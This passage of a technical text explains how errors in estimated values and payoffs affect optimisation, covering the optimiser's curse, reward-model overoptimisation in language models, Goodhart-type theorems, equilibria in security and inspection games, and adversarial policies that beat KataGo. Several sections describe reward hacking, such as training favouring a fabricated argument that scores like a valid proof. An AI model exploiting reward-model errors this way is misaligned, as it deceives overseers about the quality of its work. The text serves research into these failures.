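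For example, suppose a heater costs 0.0198 per step to run and nothing to switch off, and nobody needs the heat. Both states have an optimal value of zero. With γ = 0.99, an agent that values "on" at 0.01 and "off" at −0.01 finds the two actions equally good:

−0.0198 + 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0099 = 0.99 × (−0.01).

If it breaks the tie by leaving the heater on every time, it loses 1.98, exactly the bound.

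Values are sums over many steps, so they are usually much larger than rewards, and a small percentage error in them produces a large bound. In the machine example, a 1% error in a value of 52 is 0.52. The bound is then 103, which is about twice what the machine could ever earn, so it gives no useful information.

Comparing the errors with the gaps between action values is a better check than the general bound. From the second position in the bicycle problem, riding forward is worth 98 and riding back is worth 96. The gap is 2, so value errors below 1 can't reverse the choice, even though the general bound is infinite because γ = 1.

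### The optimiser's curse

These bounds assume the worst possible combination of errors. Random errors usually do less harm, but choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias even if each estimate is right on average, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive.

Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates exceeds the true value by about 1.54 on average. With 100 actions, the average excess is about 2.51. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. The decision-maker has no regret in this example, because every action is equally good, but the result will on average fall short of the chosen action's estimate.

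If the true values differ, the noise can also lead to a worse choice. The table gives averages for true values and noise that are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Estimate for the chosen option | Its true value | True value of the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

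A wider search increases both the disappointment and the regret, but it also finds better options. With noise of this kind, the decision-maker still benefits overall from searching more widely.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each estimate before choosing. Let m be the average true value of the available options, τ² the variance of their true values, and s² the variance of the noise in one estimate. If both are normal, Bayes' rule gives

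corrected value = m + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (estimate − m).

The correction moves noisier estimates further towards the average. Suppose a firm knows that suppliers of this kind save it 20 on average, with a variance of 25. A rough trial with a noise variance of 225 puts supplier A at 30, and a careful trial with a noise variance of 6.25 puts supplier B at 26. The corrected values are 21 for A and 24.8 for B, so the firm should choose B. If all the trials were equally noisy, the correction would not change the ranking, but it would still give the firm a realistic expectation of its savings.

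A firm that picks the option with the highest corrected value is not disappointed on average, because options with a corrected value of 24.8 have an average true value of 24.8, whether or not the firm chooses them. This holds only if the firm uses the correct m, τ² and s². It can often estimate τ² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates, but an option unlike the others may not come from the same distribution.

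### Measuring overoptimisation

In the table, the true value rises with the strength of the search. Engineers who trained language models to score well on reward models often saw the true quality rise and then fall, an effect called *overoptimisation*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it systematically.

The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because measuring true quality with people would have required a very large number of judgements. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called *proxies*, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

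They used two kinds of optimisation, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n*, a program draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved from the original policy π₀ to a new policy π using the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y from the new policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

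With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes the later decline. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 and returns to its starting level at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

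Larger proxies had a smaller β and so declined less. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make the peak come earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

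Independent normal noise can't explain these results, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even where extra length no longer helps. Their experiment doesn't measure errors in the gold labels, such as people approving answers that only look right, so the total error in practice can be larger.

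### How comparisons limit the gain

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one from a simplified model with these parts:

- Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
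- Each response is *admissible*, meaning that it is a candidate answer to a given prompt, with probability p.
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Whoever collects them chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or the future prompt.
- K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence allowed between the trained policy and a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards.

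The *gain* is the average true reward of the trained policy minus μ, which is the average reward of the base policy. However the engineers use the data, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M. For the first, it uses a general inequality that relates averages under two distributions P and Q. For any quantity f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)]. Let P describe the trained policy and Q the base policy, and let f be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, where t is any positive number. Under the base policy, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

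gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the second limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the largest reward above μ among the admissible responses that appear in the data, or zero if none is above μ. On average, at most 2pM compared responses are admissible, which gives

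E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, t·E[Z] is at most the logarithm of the right side. Dividing by t and choosing the best t as before gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, at most 600 compared responses are admissible on average, and the data-limited bound is

σ√(2 log 601) ≈ 3.58σ.

Doubling the data raises the bound only to 3.77σ. To allow for these gains, K must be at least 6.4 for the original dataset and 7.1 for the doubled one. A policy with K = 2 is limited to 2σ with either dataset. The bound is slightly loose, since the best of 600 normal draws exceeds the mean by only about 3.1σ on average.

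Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen dataset can come within a constant factor of the bound, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4. With p = 0.001, this condition requires at least 8 million comparisons. At 300,000 comparisons, 3.58σ is therefore an upper limit, with no guarantee that any method can get close to it.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The comparisons came from 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of responses each. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each M, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n, and fitted these peaks with a + b√(log M). They repeated the analysis with a second method, which weights each response by the exponential of its proxy score.

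For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the √(log M) formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a fit based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. Across all proxy sizes, it explained 97% to 99% with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. A fit based on log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √(log M), but √(log M) did significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The two functions are difficult to distinguish because they have nearly the same shape over this range of M.

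The peaks also depend on the gold model, which an engineer would not have in practice. The theorem limits the gain but does not imply a decline. If the proxy assigns each response its average true reward given the data, as in Smith and Winkler's correction, a larger K can't reduce the gain. The true reward can fall only if the proxy has some other kind of error.

### Why the true reward can fall

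Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and maximising it means moving as far as possible in that direction while staying inside the solid.

Suppose a robot can clean, tidy or wait at each step. It cleans a share x of the time and tidies a share y, so x + y can't exceed 1. The true payoff per step is x + 2y, but the estimated payoff is 3x + y. The robot starts by always waiting, then changes its policy in the direction that raises the estimated payoff fastest.

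| Stage | Cleaning | Tidying | Estimated payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No waiting time left | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

At first, the robot replaces waiting with cleaning and tidying, so the estimated and true payoffs both rise. Once it has no waiting time left, it can raise the estimated payoff only by replacing tidying with cleaning, which lowers the true payoff.

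The true payoff can fall at a boundary only if the angle between the true and estimated payoff directions is larger than the angle between the estimated direction and the perpendicular to the boundary. In this example, the angles are 45° and 27°, so a fall is possible. If tidying were truly worth 0.8 instead of 2, the first angle would be 20°, and the true payoff would rise from 0.95 at the boundary to 1 at the end. In larger problems, training reaches a series of boundaries and the second angle shrinks along the way, so a fall becomes more likely later in training.

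Karwowski and colleagues tested many combinations of small environments, true rewards and estimated rewards. Training reduced the true reward below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the errors, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The falls were smaller when agents discounted future rewards more heavily. A designer who knows the largest possible angle between the true and estimated rewards can stop training before the true reward falls, but in the experiments stopping this early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

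### Heavy-tailed errors

How often very large errors occur also matters. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve a very high estimated reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy and no gain in true reward.

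Suppose a normal policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, and that such high scores come from errors. Another policy can behave the same way except that it gives responses scoring above t with probability 10/t. These responses alone contribute at least 10 to its average score. Its KL divergence from the normal policy is about 0.15 at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000, where it departs from normal behavior in only about 1 in 100,000 cases. If the normal policy's chance of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 at t = 1,000 and would not shrink towards zero at larger t.

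A divergence budget therefore gives little protection from heavy-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy under a divergence penalty grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for text that would get an unusually high score from one of the models. Using the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have required a divergence of more than 13 and barely raised the average score. They couldn't search every possible text, and other reward models may differ.

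Light-tailed errors can still lead to a bad outcome if they depend on the true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are exact for responses whose true reward is above 1 or below −1, but have noise with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre responses in between. An estimate above 10 could come from a response with a true reward above 10 or from a mediocre response with an error of at least 9. The second is far more likely, so selecting for very high estimates produces mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence between errors and true rewards explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

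El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish between excessive optimisation that is merely useless and optimisation that does harm, and prove that the tail of the error determines which occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the true reward. Let the true reward and the error be jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately

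m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the average true reward is two thirds of the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true rewards vary more than errors (a > b), which ensures that the average true reward rises with the threshold. If errors vary more than true rewards, a strong negative covariance can make the average true reward fall instead, by 0.25 for each unit that the threshold rises when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5.

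They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors occur where the true reward is close to zero, its minimum. As the threshold rises, the average true reward among the selected options falls towards zero. It falls faster when the errors have a somewhat lighter tail, because in this construction a given large error is then associated with an even smaller true reward. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing where the errors occur as well as how heavy their tail is.

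One reason to expect such dependence in language models is that a single score can't represent everything people care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, training will favour it.

### Catastrophic outcomes

Most of these results compare a policy with the best possible one, but a policy can fall far short of the best and still be useful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimising a wrong reward produces something much worse than doing nothing useful. They call performance catastrophic if it is below a chosen threshold between two benchmarks. The *contemporary value* is the best average reward from a policy chosen without any information, such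 as random controls that leave a robot lying on the ground. The *primordial value* is the best average reward from a highly capable agent that maximises a goal unrelated to what people want.

Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the designer must supply to avoid catastrophe. Let V be the threshold, q a number slightly above the primordial value that allows for its variability, and p_att the highest average chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about one specific outcome. To stay above the threshold, the designer's reward function must contain at least

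(1/p_att) × [ V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)) ]

bits of information about the true reward.

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracketed expression is about 2.3 bits. If no specific outcome can be attained more than one time in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues would provide far too few.

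The factor 1/p_att arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Any single safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer effectively needs to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be attainable.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The reward depends only on the outcome, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment and never updates the reward afterwards. The agent then maximises this reward perfectly. Most importantly, the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about how bad a slightly different blackout would be.

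Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with equal rewards within each group, and p_att becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this chance may remain tiny, but its size depends on how broad the groups are. If the agent can reach some group, such as "the power stays on", in almost every environment, 1/p_att is close to 1 and the minimum is only a few bits. The theorem therefore shows one way a fixed reward can fail, but not how likely an actual system is to fail that way.

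They also prove that even a little information can help if the agent optimises weakly enough. For any positive number of bits, some reward function and some limit on optimisation together give a better result than the contemporary value, as long as the best uninformed policies are not always equally good.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, uses different benchmarks. The first is the *baseline value*, which people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The second is the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences, such as random arrangements of the world. The severity of a bad outcome depends on how far it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks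 a vase and leaves the value at 99.9 has lost 0.1% of the difference, while one that leaves it at 20 has lost 80%.

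## How payoff errors affect an equilibrium

In a game, the harm from a payoff error depends on how the other players respond to it. With a uniform error of ε, the guarantee for simulated games limits a player's gain from deviating alone to 2ε, but it doesn't limit a player's loss when another player deviates.

### Zero-sum games

Every two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee whatever the second player does. If every estimated payoff is within ε of the true payoff, the estimated average payoff of every pair of strategies is also within ε of the true average, and the estimated value is within ε of the true value. If the first player uses the best strategy from the estimated game, their average payoff in the true game is at least the estimated value minus ε, which is at least the true value minus 2ε.

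Suppose one patrol can cover either of two targets. The defender loses 6 if an attack succeeds at the first target and 4 if it succeeds at the second, and the attacker gains the same amount. An attack on the covered target gives both sides 0. If the patrol covers the first target with probability c, the defender's expected loss is 6(1 − c) from an attack there and 4c from an attack on the second target. The attacker picks the target with the larger expected loss, so the defender does best by making the two losses equal. This gives c = 0.6 and an expected loss of 2.4.

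If the planners overestimate the first target's value as 7, they solve 7(1 − c) = 4c and cover that target with probability c = 0.636. An attacker who knows the true values then chooses the second target, and the expected loss is 2.55.

| Assumed value of the first target | Coverage of the first target | True loss from an attack on the first target | True loss from an attack on the second target |
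|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.556 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| 6 (correct) | 0.600 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 0.636 | 2.18 | 2.55 |

An error of 1 therefore lowers the defender's payoff by 0.15 or 0.27, far less than the limit of 2. Underrating the first target is worse because it leaves the more valuable target with too little coverage. Overrating both targets by the same percentage would do no harm, since the coverage depends only on the ratio of their values.

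The effect is small partly because the players rarely reach the outcome with the wrong payoff. In equilibrium, the attacker chooses the first target 40% of the time, which makes the patrol equally useful at both targets (0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4). The patrol is absent from the first target 40% of the time, so a successful attack there happens in only 16% of cases. A small error in the payoff for that outcome changes the value of the game by about 16% of the error.

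With a coverage of 0.636, the defender's expected loss is at most 2.55 wherever the attacker strikes, even if the attacker also has the wrong values.

### Mixed equilibria

If a game isn't zero-sum, a small gain for one player can be a large loss for the other. Suppose a worker can be honest or cheat, and an inspector can check the work or not. The worker gains 1 by cheating without getting caught, and the fine for getting caught is 4. The inspector loses 1 by checking the work and 10 by missing cheating.

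| | Worker: honest | Worker: cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector: inspects** | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| **Inspector: doesn't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

If the inspector inspects with probability p, the worker's expected payoff from cheating is (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p. The worker randomises only if this equals the payoff of 0 from honesty, so p = 0.2. If the worker cheats with probability q, the inspector's expected payoff is −10q from not inspecting and −1 from inspecting. The inspector randomises only if these are equal, so q = 0.1 and the inspector's average payoff is −1.

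As in the concert game, each player's probabilities depend on the *other* player's payoffs. Raising the fine to 9 cuts the inspection rate in half, to 0.1, but leaves the cheating rate at 0.1. Doubling the inspector's loss from missed cheating halves the cheating rate but does not change the inspection rate. An inspector who misjudges this loss will therefore still inspect at the equilibrium rate, but one who misjudges the fine will not.

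Suppose the true fine is 2, but the inspector believes it is 4 and inspects 20% of the time. A worker who observes this rate expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from cheating, and so always cheats. The inspector's average payoff is then

0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−10) = −8.2

instead of −1. With a fine of 2, the equilibrium inspection rate is one third.

This result is consistent with the 2ε guarantee. The error in the fine is 2, so the guarantee allows a gain of up to 4 from deviating. If the worker cheats 10% of the time, as the estimated game predicts, he gains only 0.36 by switching to constant cheating. The same switch lowers the inspector's payoff by 7.2.

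Reducing the error doesn't solve the problem if the worker responds to even tiny differences in payoff. With a true fine of 3.9, cheating is worth 0.02 at an inspection rate of 20%, so the worker still always cheats and the inspector still gets −8.2. With a true fine of 4.1, cheating is worth −0.02, so the worker is always honest and the inspector gets −0.2. The inspector's payoff jumps because the equilibrium rate is meant to leave the worker indifferent, so a small error in the fine is enough to determine whether the worker cheats.

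### Jumps in Stackelberg games

If a worker can observe how often an inspector checks, the inspector is the leader in a Stackelberg game. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs, but the follower only has to observe the leader's strategy. When both sides move at once, an attacker who cannot see the patrols also needs to know the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the assumption that the attacker knows them much harder to justify in practice.

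Errors in the follower's payoffs can have a sudden effect. Suppose the follower is an attacker who gains 5 from a successful attack on either of two targets, while the defender loses 10 at the first and 1 at the second. Both sides get 0 from a failed attack. If one patrol covers each target half the time, the attacker expects to gain 2.5 from attacking either one. The defender expects to lose 5 if the attacker chooses the first target and 0.5 if the attacker chooses the second.

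The usual solution, *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that an indifferent follower chooses the option the leader prefers. Even coverage is then optimal, and the defender's expected loss is 0.5. Covering the first target less would lead the attacker to choose it, and covering it more would leave the second target with less protection than necessary. But if the first target is really worth 5.01 to the attacker, the attacker strictly prefers it, so an error of 0.01 raises the defender's expected loss from 0.5 to 5.

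The assumption about ties is partly justified because, as Korzhyk and colleagues point out, the leader can usually adjust the strategy slightly to break the tie. Covering the first target 51% of the time raises the leader's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.51, and the attacker still chooses the second target as long as it values the first at less than about 5.20. A smaller adjustment would increase the loss by less but protect only against smaller errors.

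If the attacker can't observe the patrols, even coverage is still the defender's equilibrium strategy. The attacker then chooses the first target with probability 1/11, which makes the patrol equally useful at both targets, and the defender's average loss is 0.91. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that when an attacker can hit only one target, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, if a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The defender in such a game can therefore choose this coverage without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

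Ties are common in security games. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, explain that when the attacker strictly prefers one target, a defender can usually do better by moving patrols there from overprotected targets. Defenders keep doing this until several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, and a tiny error in the attacker's payoffs can then change which one is attacked.

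Breaking the tie is harder with several independent defenders because they disagree about which target they would prefer the attacker to choose. In one earlier approach, each defender assumed the attack that was worst for that defender. Mutzari and colleagues object that the defenders then plan for different attacks, although only one can happen. This pessimism also applies only at an exact tie, so the defenders' payoffs still jump when the attacker's payoffs change slightly, and an exact Nash equilibrium may not exist.

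Another approach is to assume that the probability of attacking each target changes smoothly with the attacker's payoffs, and that the attacker is unlikely to choose a target clearly worse than the best one. Quantal response with a high enough λ satisfies both assumptions. In such games, robust equilibria can always be constructed, and these remain approximate equilibria after any small change in the payoffs.

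How much smoothing helps depends on how noisy the attacker is. When the two targets have even coverage and are exactly tied, a quantal-response attacker chooses each half the time, and the defender loses 2.75 on average. If the first target is worth 5.01 instead of 5, the average loss rises to 2.76 with λ = 1, but to 4.97 with λ = 1,000. A planner who assumes a noisy attacker will therefore underestimate the loss from a precise one.

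### Strict equilibria

In a *strict* equilibrium, each player would lose something by deviating alone, so there are no ties for a small error to break. If the two friends both attend Bach, the row player would lose 3 by switching and the column player would lose 2. An error of up to ε in each payoff can change the difference between two payoffs by at most 2ε, so this outcome remains an equilibrium whenever ε is below 1. More generally, if each player would lose at least g by any deviation, a strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium under any errors smaller than g/2.

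A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because each player is indifferent between the actions they randomise over. In the concert game, raising the row player's payoff for meeting at Bach from 3 to 3.1 lowers the column player's equilibrium probability of choosing Bach from 0.4 to 0.392. The mixed equilibrium still exists, but if the column player keeps using 0.4, the row player is no longer indifferent.

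Strict equilibria also remain stable when players learn their payoffs from noisy observations. In *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014) study players who keep a running total of the payoffs they observe for each action and favour actions with higher totals. They prove that, however large the noise is, play that starts near a strict equilibrium is likely to stay near it and converge to it. Players also gradually abandon any action that is worse than a particular alternative whatever the other players do.

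Players can learn which action is better from noisy payoffs because real differences accumulate faster than noise. Suppose one action is better than another by 0.1 per round, and the observed difference has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each round. After 100 rounds, the true difference in the totals is 10, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 rounds, the true difference is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 100. This works only if the noise averages zero. If the players consistently overrate the worse action by 0.2 per round, that error accumulates twice as fast as the true difference, and they learn the wrong action.

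Bravo and Mertikopoulos also show that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, players' average behaviour over time converges to equilibrium at any noise level. This requires players to gradually reduce the weight they give to their payoff totals. A constant weight speeds convergence to a strict equilibrium, but when observations are noisy and the environment keeps changing, it makes players commit too quickly.

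### Doubts about what others know

A strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium under small payoff errors when the players agree about the payoffs, but it may not when players are unsure what the others know, as Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with the *email game*. In a simplified version, two firms can each launch one half of a joint product or wait. A firm that waits earns 0. If demand is good and both launch, each earns 10. A firm that launches alone, or when demand is bad, loses 20.

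Demand is good 99% of the time, and only the first firm can observe it. If demand is good, the first firm's computer emails the second firm's computer, which automatically confirms. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each firm then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to launch.

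If everyone commonly knew that demand was good, launching together would be a strict equilibrium. Switching to waiting would cost a firm 10, so the equilibrium would survive errors of almost 5 in every payoff. In the email game, however, neither firm ever launches:

1. If demand is bad, the first firm waits.
2. If the second firm has received nothing, either demand is bad (probability 0.01) or demand is good and the message got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance of bad demand is now 50.25%. Launching would earn at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20 = −5.1, so the second firm waits.
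3. If the first firm has sent a message and received no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. There is a 50.25% chance that the second firm received nothing and will wait. Launching would again earn at most −5.1, so the first firm waits.
4. If the second firm has sent one confirmation and received no reply, the same calculation applies, and so on for every number of messages.

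When demand is good, the computers send about 100 messages on average. Both firms then know that demand is good, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but they still wait.

The firms could coordinate if the computers sent fewer messages. If the first computer sends a single email and the second does not confirm it, the first firm is 99% sure that the email arrived. If the second firm launches whenever it gets the email, the first expects 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 from launching. Confirmations eliminate this equilibrium because one firm always ends up without a reply to its last message, which leaves it only about 50% sure that the message arrived.

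Dov Monderer and Dov Samet explained the difference in 1989 with the idea of *common p-belief*. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on. If p is close enough to 1, players can still follow any strict equilibrium of the commonly known game. The single email creates common p-belief with p = 0.99, but the chain of confirmations never does.

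In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked which equilibria survive *every* arrangement of information in which the payoffs are almost certainly the stated ones. A player's threshold is how likely the others must be to play their part in the equilibrium for the player's own part to be best. Kajii and Morris proved that an equilibrium survives if the players' thresholds add up to less than 1. In the email game, each firm's threshold for launching is 2/3. These add up to 4/3, so launching does not meet this condition. The threshold for waiting is 1/3 for each firm, which adds up to 2/3, so waiting survives.

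The result therefore depends on the size of the possible loss. If a firm lost 5 instead of 20 by launching alone, each firm would need only a 1/3 probability that the other would launch, and launching together would remain an equilibrium. The calculation in the third step would give 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 5 ≈ 2.5, so a firm that received no confirmation would still launch.

Kajii and Morris also showed that some games have no equilibrium that survives every such arrangement. The equilibrium of the inspection game does survive, because it remains the only one even if the players can coordinate through shared signals. This result doesn't apply to the inspector who has the fine wrong, because it assumes that the players' payoffs are almost certainly right.

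Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2007. An action is *rationalisable* if a player could reasonably choose it while believing that the others are rational, that they believe everyone else is rational, and so on. When good demand is common knowledge, both launching and waiting are rationalisable. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that for any rationalisable action, some slight change in the player's beliefs makes it the *only* rationalisable one. The new beliefs can be as close as desired to the old ones about the payoffs, about the other player's beliefs about the payoffs, and so on for any chosen number of levels. An analyst who can check only a limited number of levels therefore has no basis for predicting one action rather than the other.

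This differs from Kajii and Morris's result, in which waiting has an advantage. They require unusual payoffs to be unlikely from the start, under probabilities that both firms share. Weinstein and Yildiz consider only the beliefs a firm holds when it chooses, even if the firm was very unlikely to end up with those beliefs.

These results have drawn several replies. Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that people who saw 17 on the screen would refuse to act if the possible loss was only slightly larger than the gain. Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2014 that if players reason only a limited number of steps, doubts beyond that depth don't affect their choices, so the chain of reasoning stops before it reaches a firm that has seen enough messages.

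Another reply is that Weinstein and Yildiz have to assume that, for every action, players can't entirely rule out payoffs that would make it best whatever the others do. In the email game, bad demand makes waiting best whatever the other firm does, but nothing does the same for launching. Doubts can therefore lead a firm to wait when it would otherwise launch, but not the reverse. An analyst who can rule out such extreme payoffs may also be able to rule out some of the beliefs that cause trouble.

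The most practical reply is that Weinstein and Yildiz count two sets of beliefs as close even if they differ completely at high levels. If beliefs must be close at every level at once, as with common p-belief, strict equilibria survive. Whether this stronger condition holds depends on how the players learned the payoffs. A public announcement usually satisfies it, while a chain of private messages may not. More accurate payoff estimates can't show whether the condition holds, so an analyst who expects players to coordinate also needs to find out what they know about each other.

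### Go programs with wrong values

The payoffs in Go are exact and commonly known, since the rules determine who has won. But a Go program can't calculate every possible continuation, so it uses a learned value function to estimate its chance of winning from each position. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned its value function by playing against itself. On each move it searches ahead and uses this function to evaluate the positions it reaches. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

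In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat a fixed version of KataGo. These adversaries could make only legal moves, but during training they could query KataGo's network for its response to any position. They learned only from their own moves, so that they would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the corrected program. This one exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured.

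This *cyclic* adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but the search relies on the same faulty values.

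In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. The researchers compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. A few parts of one layer responded very differently to the two positions. Later training against the attack changed the same parts, which suggests that they are involved in the misjudgement.

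The adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. An equilibrium strategy that played each colour equally often would win at least half its games on average against any opponent, so KataGo is far from equilibrium. Self-play gave KataGo accurate values for the positions that self-play games usually reach, but the adversary steers the game towards positions where KataGo's values are wrong. The optimiser's curse has a similar effect, but here an opponent, rather than the decision-maker, searches for the errors.

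A human can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

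### Defences in Go

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with cyclic attacks in progress. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

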